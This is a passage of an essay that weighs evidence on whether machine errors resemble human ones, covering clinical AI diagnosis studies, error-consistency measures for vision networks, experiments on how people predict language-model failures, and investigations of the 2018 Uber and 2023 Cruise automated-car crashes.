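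Those models are now old. In *Patient Register Does Not Alter Clinical AI Diagnosis*, Xia (2026) gave newer ones 400 real cases from a Shanghai hospital and asked for a diagnosis without offering options. Xia rewrote each case in six styles, including anxious, dialectal and poorly educated. In Chinese, GPT-6.2 Astra gave the recorded diagnosis in 97.9 to 99.1 per cent of cases, depending on the style, and Claude Fable 5.2 in 97.5 to 98.2 per cent. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) compared the Doctorina system with eight physicians on primary-care cases. Doctorina named the right diagnosis more often than each physician, by 6.7 to 46.7 percentage points, though with only about 30 cases per physician.

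Results like Xia's make it hard to argue that the best models depend on answer options. But the cases covered 35 common conditions, and Xia excluded incomplete records and patients without a definite diagnosis. The models also saw which department the patient had visited, which narrows the possibilities. None of the cases tested how the models handle unfamiliar situations.

Xia also changed only details that should make no difference. *MedEinst* (2026) tested whether models respond to details that matter, as a good doctor must, by altering cases so that the familiar diagnosis no longer fit. Leading models of the time did well on ordinary cases but often still gave the familiar diagnosis on the altered ones. Psychologists call this failing in people the Einstellung effect.

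Testing a model on questions from real use avoids some of these problems. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) sampled questions that American physicians had sent to one AI platform during a week in June, and had physicians grade the answers. Ordinary statistics justify relying on the result for similar questions from similar users, even if the model doesn't think like a doctor. The justification weakens if doctors start asking about other things.

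### What a pass is still good for

An exam score still gives a useful upper limit on a model's ability. In the formula, the score can't be lower than *k*, so a model that scores 65 per cent with the options in view can name at most about 65 per cent of the answers without them. A hospital can therefore reject a weak model on its exam result alone, which costs much less than a trial on real cases.

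Exam scores can also help to rank models, but less reliably. In Nananukul and Kejriwal's experiment, the larger models' average lead over smaller ones from the same companies grew from 10.1 to 13.4 points when the answer options were removed. But in Alaa and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4 was 17 points ahead of Llama 3 on the exam and 20 points behind it on the hospital notes.

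## Whether machines and people fail on the same inputs

Two candidates with the same exam score can get different questions wrong. The medical exam studies provide little evidence on whether models and doctors miss the same questions, because they had no measure of how much one person's mistakes overlap with another's. Vision researchers have this measure because they have shown the same pictures to several people and several networks and recorded which ones each got wrong.

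Their results bear on the second and third premises because they show how well one person's errors predict another person's errors and a machine's.

### Counting shared errors

Error consistency is the degree to which two decision-makers err on the same cases, beyond what their accuracies alone would produce. The correction for accuracy is needed because two people who are each right 90 per cent of the time will usually both be right, even if their errors are unrelated. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, adapted an older statistic, Cohen's kappa (κ), to measure error consistency between people and neural networks.

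Write *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> for the two accuracies. If the errors are unrelated, the two will be both right or both wrong on this share of cases:

*c*<sub>exp</sub> = *p*<sub>1</sub>*p*<sub>2</sub> + (1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)

Write *c*<sub>obs</sub> for the share on which they really were both right or both wrong. Then

κ = (*c*<sub>obs</sub> − *c*<sub>exp</sub>) / (1 − *c*<sub>exp</sub>)

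A κ of 0 means that the errors overlap no more than expected by chance, and a κ of 1 means that the two observers err on exactly the same cases. For two observers who are each 90 per cent accurate, *c*<sub>exp</sub> is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. If they agree on 90 per cent of cases, κ is 0.08/0.18, or 0.44. If they agree on 83 per cent, κ is 0.01/0.18, or 0.06. The table shows what this means for 1,000 pictures, of which each observer gets 100 wrong.

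| Observed agreement | κ | Both wrong | Only one wrong | Chance that the second is wrong if the first is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.82 | 0 | 10 | 180 | 10% |
| 0.83 | 0.06 | 15 | 170 | 15% |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 50 | 100 | 50% |
| 1.00 | 1 | 100 | 0 | 100% |

The measure does not account for which wrong answer each observer gave. If a person mistakes a blurred cat for a dog and a network mistakes it for a kettle, that counts as a shared error.

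κ also can't be high when the two observers' accuracies are far apart, as Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) stress in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*. If one observer is 95 per cent accurate and the other 70 per cent, κ is only 0.22 even when the second gets wrong every picture that the first does. A low κ may therefore mean only that one observer makes many more errors than the other.

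### Networks that err together

In the 2020 experiments, people and sixteen image networks sorted altered pictures into 16 categories, such as dog and chair. Some pictures were line drawings, some were black silhouettes, and others combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. The networks were all convolutional, which means they scan a picture with small filters, and all had learned from ImageNet.

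In all three experiments, the networks' errors overlapped more with each other than people's errors did. The overlap between networks' and people's errors was close to chance on the line drawings and the mixed pictures. On the mixed pictures, κ averaged 0.331 between people but 0.068 between people and ResNet-50, a standard network. CORnet-S, a network modelled on the primate visual system, was no closer to people, with a κ of 0.066, but its κ with ResNet-50 was 0.711.

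The mixed pictures probably exaggerate the difference. A picture of a cat with an elephant's skin has no obvious right answer, and people mostly go by shape while these networks relied heavily on texture. A κ near zero on such pictures is partly a result of those different preferences.

Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) made a larger comparison in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*. They published modelvshuman, a collection of 17 sets of altered pictures with 85,120 answers from 90 people, and ran 52 networks on the same pictures. The best networks were more accurate than people on most of the sets. More accurate networks' errors overlapped more with people's errors on five sets, including sketches and blurred pictures, but not on the other twelve.

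Geirhos and colleagues suggest that networks make similar errors because they learned from the same photographs and picked up the same shortcuts. They found that two copies of one design trained on different pictures made less similar errors than two different designs trained on the same pictures.

This weakens the third premise a little. An engineer who knows where older networks failed has some idea where a new one trained on the same data will fail, much as a driving examiner can learn about one driver from others. But the engineer can't rely on that knowledge when the training data change.

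*The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness* (Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann, 2022) compared 146 children aged 4 to 15, nine adults and five networks. In one experiment, 48 of the children and three of the adults named objects in grey pictures in which up to 35 per cent of the pixels had turned black or white at random. On these pictures, κ averaged 0.361 between people of different age groups and 0.127 between networks and people.

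To put those figures in context, suppose every person and network gets 75 per cent of the pictures right. If one person gets a picture wrong, the chance that a person from another age group also gets it wrong is about 52 per cent. For a network, the chance is about 35 per cent, not far above its 25 per cent error rate across all the pictures. A small child's errors therefore predict an adult's better than a network's do. This is good evidence for the second premise, at least for recognizing objects, though it would be stronger with more than three adults.

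The five networks' errors did not overlap much either, with an average κ of at most 0.18 at every noise level. Their training sets ranged from 1.3 million to 3.6 billion pictures, so the low overlap fits the idea that shared training data produce shared errors. Their accuracies also differed widely, which would lower κ regardless of training data.

### Comparing at equal difficulty

These averages combine conditions that are hard to compare. A little blur may barely affect people's accuracy, while one setting of another distortion makes every picture unrecognizable. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) puts all the distortions on one scale by using human accuracy to measure difficulty. It uses 65 conditions from modelvshuman, each a particular distortion at a particular strength, with answers from four people per condition.

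They first converted each accuracy *a* to ln(*a*/(1 − *a*)), which spreads out the scores that bunch up near 100 per cent. The difficulty score of a condition is then

Δ = (*l*<sub>d</sub> − *l*<sub>ud</sub>) / *s*<sub>ud</sub>

where *l*<sub>d</sub> and *l*<sub>ud</sub> are the mean converted accuracies on distorted and undistorted pictures, and *s*<sub>ud</sub> is the standard deviation on the undistorted ones. In their data *l*<sub>ud</sub> was 2.14, which corresponds to about 89 per cent, and *s*<sub>ud</sub> was 0.28. A distortion that cut everyone's accuracy to 70 per cent would score (0.85 − 2.14)/0.28, or about −4.6.

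A clustering method sorted the scores into four regimes. People did about as well in the "reference" regime as on undistorted pictures. They lost a moderate amount of accuracy in "near" conditions and a great deal in "far" conditions. They were guessing in "extreme" conditions, so Xu and colleagues left those out of the comparison with machines because guesses provide no information about how people see. The regimes seem to reflect real differences, since the pattern of people's errors depended more on the regime than on the type of distortion.

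They then tested 31 models from three families: convolutional networks; vision transformers, which cut a picture into patches and compute how the patches relate; and vision-language models such as CLIP. For each model, they averaged error consistency with a second measure, how often two observers who are both wrong give the same wrong answer. They divided the result by the same average for pairs of people.

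In near conditions, convolutional networks and vision-language models made more human-like errors than vision transformers did. In far conditions, vision transformers matched vision-language models, and both made more human-like errors than convolutional networks, whose error consistency with people fell almost to zero under heavy blur and noise. Vision-language models made the most consistently human-like errors, but no model agreed with people nearly as closely as people agreed with each other.

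How the ranking changes as pictures degrade matters more for new conditions than the ranking itself. Convolutional networks made fairly human-like errors on slightly degraded pictures but not on more degraded ones, so a test in mild conditions would not have predicted their errors in worse ones. Accuracy on clear pictures didn't predict how human-like a model's errors would be either. Vision transformers were often more accurate than convolutional networks on clear pictures, but their errors on slightly degraded ones were the least human-like.

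Xu and colleagues could not tell how much of this comes from the design of the models, because the vision-language models also had different training data.

People also tended to get the same pictures wrong in near conditions, but their errors depended more on the individual as the pictures got harder. By contrast, Huber's team had found that people's errors overlapped more at higher noise levels, probably because most adults could still recognize the pictures at the highest level, while clear pictures produced too few errors to compare. If Xu's pattern holds more widely, one person's errors are least useful for predicting another's in the hardest conditions, where a licensing authority most needs to rely on other people's records.

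### How far to trust the figures

For years, researchers published κ without a margin of error. Klein and colleagues estimated one by picking pictures at random from an experiment's results, with repeats allowed, and recalculating κ. They repeated this thousands of times and took the middle 95 per cent of the values as the confidence interval.

The intervals are wide and can span 0.2 with 400 pictures, about as much as the whole difference between people and machines in modelvshuman. The line-drawing experiment of 2020 used 160 pictures. When Klein and colleagues reanalysed all of modelvshuman, the general finding held up, and people were clearly more consistent with one another than with models. But each model's interval overlapped with those of its neighbours in the ranking. Xu's conclusions about families of models are therefore safer than any ranking of single models from the same data.

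They recommend at least 1,000 pictures per observer and a task on which accuracy is around 75 per cent and never above 90. They also found that, in modelvshuman, two people were closer in accuracy than a person and a model were, so some of the gap between the two kinds of pair comes from this difference in accuracy matching.

The choice of pictures can also create what looks like a basic difference in how people and machines see. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020) discusses an experiment that cropped or blurred photographs until most people could no longer name the object. At that threshold, one small further reduction cut people's success rate by 71 percentage points on average but machines' by only 14. When the threshold was based on a machine's failures instead, the machine's success rate fell more than people's.

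In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) studied networks trained to withstand tiny malicious changes to a picture. They generated 1,008 pictures, each designed to make one network confident of one label, such as "lion", and another network confident of a different one. Sixty people chose between the two labels. Each of the four networks matched people's choices about half the time on the pictures designed for it, whereas a participant's choices matched the majority view of the other participants about 86 per cent of the time.

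The networks' low figure is mostly a result of the study's design. Whichever label a person picks, exactly one of the two networks agrees, so the four networks must average 50 per cent. The study did find that none of the four was much more human-like than the others. Seventeen similar networks that had played no part in making the pictures provided a fairer test. They agreed with participants 67.3 per cent of the time, while participants agreed with each other 81.3 per cent of the time. The gap is clear, though these pictures are unusually good at revealing such gaps.

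### Different errors are not more errors

A machine can make different errors from people and still make fewer of them. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) invented six image distortions strange enough to be rare even among billions of pictures from the internet, such as rebuilding a photograph from small photographs used as tiles. They compared 58 vision models with 19 people in a laboratory. The best model was far more accurate than the best person on three of the distortions, including one that covers parts of the object with stickers. The two were about equally accurate on the other three, although people beat every model on the strongest version of one.

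Even so, κ between models and people was only 0 to 0.4, about the same as for older and weaker models. Li and colleagues conclude that the best models succeed by using cues people don't use, probably including the background. Someone relying on their experience of human vision would not have predicted which pictures these models got wrong, but should still have chosen the model if they wanted the fewest errors.

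On some tasks, machines make more errors than people do, and different ones. In *Multimodal Language Models Cannot Spot Spatial Inconsistencies* (2026), the models missed most of the inconsistencies that fooled people, and many others. When people and models were wrong about the same item, they rarely gave the same wrong answer. This result is worse for machines than the one in *LAION-C*, but κ could be low in both, so κ means little unless the accuracies are reported with it.

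Newer models have improved faster in accuracy than in resemblance to people. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors in a Decade of Vision-Language AI* (2026) examined scene descriptions and found that recent models made fewer errors of every type. One type remained significant, which suggests that models sometimes rely on different parts of a picture than people do.

### The use of an unlike colleague

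Low consistency can be an advantage when one reader checks another, as in hospitals where two radiologists read each scan, because errors that both make go unnoticed. In the table above, two observers with a κ of 0.44 are both wrong on 50 pictures in 1,000, and two with a κ of 0.06 on only 15. If a third person settled every disagreement correctly, only these shared errors would remain, but that person would have 170 disagreements to settle for the second pair, compared with 100 for the first.

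People are predictable because they resemble one another, but this also makes them poor checks on one another, since they tend to make the same mistakes. In a cancer-diagnosis experiment in *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), unaided participants were right 67.8 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote raised accuracy to 70.5 per cent, but it would have reached 75.6 per cent if their errors had been independent.

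Doctors and language models seem to complement each other better. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* reports that most of the models outperformed the average physician, but when a model failed to list the right diagnosis, individual physicians named it in 30 to 38 per cent of cases. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), people and a model were about equally accurate, and their errors overlapped less than those of two different models.

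A second machine can also help, provided it isn't a copy of the first. *From Seeing to Reporting* (2026) tested ways to catch errors when a model must click on the right point in an image. Running GPT-6.1 a second time exposed 4 of its 23 errors, while running a different model exposed 14.

Even when a person and a model make different errors, combining their judgments doesn't guarantee a better result, because someone still has to decide which one to believe. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) works out how their errors must be related for the two together to do better than either alone. The conditions are strict, and current models did not meet them on a range of forecasting tasks. Prompts meant to make the models' errors less like people's had little effect.

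### The same errors by different methods

Even if a future model reached human levels of consistency, that would not be enough to conclude that it sees as people do, or to give it the trust that a licensed driver gets. Geirhos and colleagues warned against this conclusion in 2020, noting that two sorting programs can put every list in the same order by entirely different steps. Convolutional networks may be a real example. Texture and shape usually go together in mildly degraded pictures, so a network that relies on texture can agree with people who rely on shape, until heavy blur removes the texture.

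Shared errors can also come from the pictures themselves. If 20 per cent of pictures were so dark that any observer got 42 per cent of them wrong, and any observer got 2 per cent of the rest wrong, each observer would be 90 per cent accurate. Two observers with nothing in common, whose errors were independent within each group, would then have a κ of 0.28, not far below the 0.331 between people in 2020.

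A low κ doesn't prove that the methods differ either. Two radiologists with identical training who erred only when tired would err on different scans, so their κ would be near 0. Such lapses may be one reason agreement between people is so modest.

### Flashed pictures and real roads

The people in modelvshuman saw each picture for a fifth of a second, followed by visual noise that cut short further processing. This allowed a fair comparison with networks that process a picture in a single pass, but Geirhos and colleagues note that people might do better with more time. A driver approaching a flooded junction has several seconds and a moving view, and a radiologist can look at a scan again.

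Some of the distortions have rough counterparts outside the laboratory, such as fog for low contrast and a dirty lens for blur. Others, such as scrambling the fine structure of a picture, have none. The task was also only to choose one of 16 names for a single object, whereas a driver who recognizes a cyclist may still misjudge where the cyclist is going.

The machines in modelvshuman were not complete driving or diagnostic systems. A driverless car may combine several cameras with radar and a map, so it can misread one image without making a driving error. To find out whether such a car and a human driver misjudge the same junctions, researchers would have to test both on the same recorded or simulated approaches, using enough of them for each to make many mistakes.

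## Whether people can predict where a machine will fail

A machine can make mistakes that no person would make and still be easy to predict. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a calculator, which is better than anyone at arithmetic but can't hold a conversation. People rely on calculators without hesitation, different as they are from a person, because they know what calculators can do. So the low overlap between human and machine errors doesn't settle the fourth premise, that human failures are familiar and machine failures are not.

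Researchers can test the premise if "familiar" means predictable. They show an observer some of a person's or machine's answers, ask how likely that person or machine is to get another question right, and compare the prediction with the result. If the premise is true, observers should predict people's results more accurately than machines' results.

### From one answer to the next

*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) reports a large survey of this kind. Participants read a question and estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer it correctly. They then saw how the model had answered a different question, and could revise their estimate. Here *b*(*x*|*f*) is the belief that model *f* will get question *x* right, and *b*(*x*|*x*′, *f*) is that belief after seeing the model's answer to *x*′. The second is the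 **human generalization function**, which describes how people form expectations from what they have seen.

The survey collected 18,972 judgments on questions from 79 tasks, including law, chemistry and logic puzzles. For most random pairs of questions, seeing the answer to one did not change people's expectations about the other. The changes that did occur followed a pattern. Given one pair that had changed expectations and one that had not, a small language model trained on the survey correctly identified which was which about 81 per cent of the time.

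The participants' inferences followed consistent patterns but were often wrong. For example, people who saw Llama-2 70B correctly calculate an economic quantity became more confident that it could do basic arithmetic, but it then got the arithmetic wrong.

A smaller experiment by Vafa and colleagues tests the fourth premise more directly, because it compares predictions about people with predictions about models. It used 585 judgments on chemistry and logic questions. Participants predicted people's performance more accurately than models'. Their more confident predictions were also more accurate for people, but not clearly for models. Participants knew that the answers came from either people or AI systems, but not which, so prejudice against machines can't explain these differences. The result supports the premise, but the experiment covered only two subject areas, 15 human test-takers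 and models that are now old.

### How a better model can do worse

A model that can answer every question another can, and more, can't score lower on a fixed test, but it could score lower when people choose which questions to give each model.

Vafa and colleagues imagine two models that are perfect at arithmetic. The weaker model can do nothing else, while the stronger one can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which is simpler. A user who sees the stronger model solve multivariable problems will probably trust it with single-variable ones.

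Suppose there are 100 questions of each type, a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 9, and a question the user withholds scores 0.

| Model and user | Questions the user gives it | Right | Wrong | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | Arithmetic | 100 | 0 | +100 |
| Stronger model, user unaware of the gap | All three types | 200 | 100 | −700 |
| Stronger model, user aware of the gap | Arithmetic and multivariable calculus | 200 | 0 | +200 |

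On a test of all 300 questions, the stronger model would get 200 right and the weaker model 100. But for the unaware user, the stronger model does worse than the weaker one whenever a wrong answer does more harm than a right answer does good.

Vafa and colleagues prove that a reversal is possible for any such pair of models, provided the stronger one makes some mistake and the weaker one gets something right. They imagine a user who gives the stronger model only a question it gets wrong and the weaker model only a question it gets right. The proof does not establish how often reversals happen.

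They scored eight real models against people's expectations, using the survey to estimate *b*, the probability people would give to a model answering a question correctly. A model scores *b* for a question it gets right and α(1 − *b*) for one it gets wrong, where α is the harm of an error relative to the benefit of a right answer. They then divided the total by the highest possible score. For a given α, a person should use the model only when *b* is at least α/(1 + α), which is 50 per cent when α is 1 and 99 per cent when α is 99. GPT-4 had the best score of the eight at the 50 per cent threshold and the worst at 99 per cent.

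This reversal is weaker than it sounds. At the 99 per cent threshold, all eight scores were between 0.379 and 0.392. The score there depends almost entirely on the questions a model got wrong, and roughly equals the average chance of failure that people gave those questions. So people gave each model, on average, about a 60 per cent chance of success on the questions it failed. GPT-4's errors were only slightly harder to foresee than the others', and the score does not reflect that it made fewer of them.

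### Judging machines by what people find hard

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, offer an explanation for these mistakes, which they call human projection. People assume that what is hard for a person is hard for a machine. If δ<sub>H</sub> is a task's difficulty for people and δ<sub>A</sub> its difficulty for the AI, the difficulty that an observer expects the AI to have is

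λδ<sub>H</sub> + (1 − λ)δ<sub>A</sub>

where λ runs from 0 (no projection) to 1 (full projection).

Projection also affects what people learn from an error. Suppose a strong student solves 95 per cent of easy problems and 60 per cent of hard ones, while a weak student solves 70 per cent of easy problems and 10 per cent of hard ones. The weak student is six times as likely to fail an easy problem (30 per cent against 5), but only 2.25 times as likely to fail a hard one (90 per cent against 40). Failing an easy problem is therefore much stronger evidence that a student is weak. Applying the same inference to a machine is misleading if the machine fails easy and hard problems equally often.

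In August 2023, Dreyfuss and Raux tested a version of ChatGPT on 414 school maths problems. It solved 82 per cent of them, and whether it solved a problem was not significantly related to how many people got that problem wrong. They then asked 911 people to predict how ChatGPT would do and 222 others to predict how a randomly chosen person would do.

On average, people expected ChatGPT to solve 80 per cent of the problems, which was very close to the actual share, but they were wrong about which ones it would solve. They lowered their estimate for ChatGPT by 0.32 percentage points for each extra percentage point of people who failed a problem, when the right adjustment was close to zero.

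Participants misjudged other people too. The researchers defined difficulty as the share of people who failed, so estimates of people's success should have fallen by a full point for each point of difficulty, but participants lowered theirs by only 0.67. They underestimated people on easy problems and overestimated them on hard ones. By this measure, they were at least as far off about people as about ChatGPT. But they were right that people fail more often on harder problems, and their predictions separated successes from failures much better for people than for ChatGPT.

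Feedback didn't fully correct the projection. In another experiment, participants chose 60 times whether a person or an AI should solve a maths problem, and saw after each choice whether the problem was solved. People solved 78 per cent of the easy problems and 23 per cent of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66 per cent of each, so the best policy was to give the AI only the hard ones. When the researchers called the AI "Morgan" and presented it in human terms, 34 per cent of participants ended up giving it both kinds, compared with 15 per cent when it was presented as a "black box".

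The AI's success rates were the same in both groups, so the difference came from what participants believed about it. Each group had fewer than 60 people, but an earlier, larger sample had also shown less overuse of the black box. More than half of the participants in each group of the smaller sample found the best policy.

Dreyfuss and Raux also showed parents useless answers from a real parenting chatbot. Some were understandable mistakes, like advice on where to install a car seat when the question was which one to buy. Others were equally useless but stranger, like advice about baby food. Afterwards, 49 per cent of parents who saw the understandable mistakes chose a link to the chatbot over one to parenting articles, compared with 39 per cent of those who saw the strange ones.

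Dreyfuss and Raux regard this extra distrust as an error because most of the chatbot's answers were very useful, but it shouldn't count entirely against the parents.

A strange mistake shows that an observer's understanding of the system is partly wrong, which is a reason to trust that understanding less on untested questions.

Strange errors, such as failures on easy tasks, don't always reduce people's trust in a machine more than ordinary errors do. Anthis and colleagues had 577 American adults watch an AI tool attempt ten diagrams. The researchers planted one, three or five errors, either in the simplest diagrams or in the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool, with a 50-cent reward if it succeeded. More errors lowered the average bid from 27 cents to 21. Bids averaged 23 cents after errors on simple diagrams and 25 cents after errors on complex ones, a difference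 too small for the study to distinguish from chance.

Anthis and colleagues explain this by distinguishing two properties of a machine's failures, whether they match what users expected and how clearly users can see the pattern. Both patterns in their experiment were easy to see. If they are right, a machine's failures don't have to resemble human ones for users to predict them, as long as users can learn the pattern.

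### Learning where a machine fails

People learn how accurate a machine is, but slowly. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people used a simulated AI for grammar, travel planning and questions about pictures, with a different fixed accuracy on each. Participants revised their beliefs about its accuracy in the right direction, but at about half the rate implied by probability theory. For example, someone whose belief about the accuracy starts at Beta(8, 2), with a mean of 0.80, and who sees five successes in ten tries should lower that mean to 0.65. At half the rate, it would still be a little above 0.70.

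Beliefs also carried over from one task to the next. For every 10 points more accurate people believed the AI was at the end of one task, they expected it to be 3 to 4 points more accurate at the start of the next. This resembles the inference behind a licence, where success in one setting raises expectations in another. The inference is reasonable if a machine that is good at one task tends to be good at others, but here the researchers had set the AI's accuracy on each task separately. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, a 2023 study, found that people expect an AI's abilities to be closely related even after seeing evidence against it.

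How much people learn depends partly on what they already know. Han, Balepur and colleagues (2026) gave 45 people machine translations of French speech into English in *Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration*. Participants earned points by sending only the sentences with serious errors to a professional translator. Those with intermediate or fluent French got better with practice, while those with only basic French struggled to improve. Participants noticed incomplete sentences most easily and had the most trouble with errors that depended on the topic. Highlighting the errors improved their results but made them rely on the highlights, so they learned less about the system.

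Direct teaching can also help people predict a model's failures. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) asked 20 people whether they would use a language model for each of 20 exam questions, taught them its strengths and weaknesses, and asked again. Eighteen of the 20 got better at predicting its failures. An earlier experiment found no benefit from such teaching, but it measured how many questions people got right with the model's help, and someone can know that the model will fail without knowing the answer.

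After the lessons, people's accuracy at predicting failures rose from 60 to 92 per cent on elementary maths but fell from 64 to 12 per cent on moral scenarios, apparently because they used the descriptions on questions the descriptions didn't fit. The participants were mostly doctoral students in language technology and their friends, and the study had no comparison group that went without the lessons.

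Some models also have fewer failure patterns that people could be taught. Stringham and colleagues looked for types of school maths problem that a model got wrong at least a third of the time. GPT-3.5 Turbo had five, which together accounted for 37.6 per cent of its errors. The more capable GPT-4o had one, which accounted for 11.2 per cent, so someone who learned to avoid that type would still meet almost 89 per cent of GPT-4o's errors without warning. Two models are too few to show a trend, and sorting the problems more finely might reveal other patterns, but a machine's errors could become harder to predict by problem type as it becomes more accurate.

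### Familiar to whom?

Familiarity depends on both the machine and the observer. In the table, the same model scores −700 with one user and +200 with another, and the users differ only in what they know. Stringham's participants got better at predicting a model that had not changed. Familiarity with people also depends on experience. Most patients, for example, would not have expected radiologists to miss the gorilla.

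The fourth premise therefore partly reflects people's experience so far, since they have spent their lives among other people and only a few years with language models. The gap should narrow as they gain experience with the models, and Vafa and colleagues expect the human generalization function to change over time. What people learn about a machine also applies to every copy of it but, like the machine's track record, may not apply to the next version.

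But some of the difficulty comes from the machine, because even long experience helps little if the errors follow no pattern that a person can recognize. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes systems in which a small change of wording can turn a right answer into a wrong one, so a model that does well on average is still hard to use. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), a review from July, concludes that newer models' abilities remain uneven, and that people are still more reliable on long tasks and better at dealing with real novelty.

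Experience may also not carry over to new conditions. Han's participants practised on one kind of task, and Stringham's answered the same questions before and after the lesson. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025), a small study of people using AI agents, found that participants' understanding came from trial and error and remained specific to the task.

Software may be better than people at predicting where a machine will fail. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) recorded the internal activity of language models after they had read a question but before they began to answer. A simple classifier trained on trivia questions could predict from this activity whether the answer would be right, even on quite different sets of knowledge questions. Its predictions were better than those based on the models' own statements of confidence. Such a classifier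 might therefore warn users of errors they couldn't foresee themselves.

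## Failures of automated cars in unusual situations

The studies of human and machine errors used pictures, exam questions and diagrams, so strange mistakes in them hurt nobody. Driverless cars have made strange mistakes on public roads, and investigators have traced some of them almost second by second. Their reports help test the claims that machines fail when conditions change and that nobody can predict how.

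In some of the best-documented failures of automated cars, a rare scene confused the cameras. Several others happened in situations drivers meet every week, and in some cases the car had correctly identified the hazard.

### From sensors to brakes

The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates transport accidents and recommends improvements. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes how a test car that Uber ran in 2018 turned sensor readings into movement. The process has five steps:

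1. **Sensing.** Cameras record images, while radar and lidar send out radio waves and laser light and measure distance from the time the reflection takes to return.
2. **Classification.** Software groups the readings into objects, tracks each one and labels it. Uber's labels were vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist and "other".
3. **Prediction.** The program estimates where each object will go, based on its label and its earlier positions.
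4. **Planning.** The program chooses a path and speed that avoid the predicted paths and follow the rules of the road.
5. **Control.** The car steers, accelerates or brakes to carry out the plan.

Perception consists of sensing and classification. Prediction and planning are most like a driver's judgement. A step fails if its result is wrong even though the information it received was good enough to produce a correct one, so several steps can fail in the same crash.

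### A woman pushing a bicycle

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated Uber car hit and killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a lit, dry road, away from any crossing. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reports that Uber's fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times.

Radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was about 110 metres away. Uber let the program brake at up to 7 metres per second squared, enough to stop a car from 45 mph in about 29 metres. The radar therefore detected her early enough for the car to stop well short of her. The next table shows how the program interpreted the readings.

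| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between the next lane and stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
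| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The program never labelled her a pedestrian, and its design did not account for people crossing the road outside a crosswalk. The wrong label didn't have to lead to her death, because something that has moved steadily across one lane will probably enter the next, whatever it is.

The program could not draw this conclusion because it discarded an object's earlier positions every time the label changed, and a single position doesn't show speed or direction. It therefore failed at prediction as well as classification. It treated an "other" object as stationary and assumed that a vehicle or bicycle with a steady label would travel along its lane.

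The car's planning also failed. By the time the program determined that she was in the car's path, avoiding her would have taken harder braking than Uber allowed. Uber had programmed a one-second pause before any braking in such emergencies because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The human operator was supposed to step in, but the car gave no alert when the pause began. After the pause, the program sounded an alert and planned only a gentle slowdown, because Uber had not allowed it to brake hard just to make a crash less severe.

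The car hit her at 39 mph. If it had braked at 7 metres per second squared over the last 22 metres, it would have slowed to about 18 mph, or somewhat more because brakes take time to reach full force. Volvo, which built the car, had fitted an emergency braking system, but Uber's set-up switched it off whenever Uber's program was driving. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, that system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 versions of the woman's movements and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three.

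The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the pedestrian or reduce the force of the impact. Camera footage shows the pedestrian only in the last two seconds, but investigators who visited the site at the same time of night could see considerably further than the video suggests. The car's operator had spent about a third of the drive looking down towards her phone, and looked up about a second before the impact. The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing factor.

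The operator had a lapse and could presumably have seen the woman on another night, but the program had a gap in competence and would have mishandled the same sensor readings every time. Because the program's error was repeatable, Uber could test a repair by running the recorded data through a later version, which kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed. Uber reported that this version identified a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the time of impact and would have started braking more than 4 seconds before it. This is strong evidence about this crash, but weaker evidence about how the program would handle other unusual pedestrians, because Uber's engineers knew the case when they made the changes.

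### A frontal impact taken for a side impact

On 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi run by Cruise dragged a woman about 20 feet along a San Francisco street. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) reconstructs the events from reports that Cruise commissioned from a law firm and the engineering consultancy Exponent. He warns that these reports probably present Cruise as favourably as possible.

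The woman crossed against the signal, passed in front of the Cruise car and stopped in the next lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way. A human driver in a Nissan hit her at about 22 mph without braking first, threw her into the Cruise car's path and left the scene.

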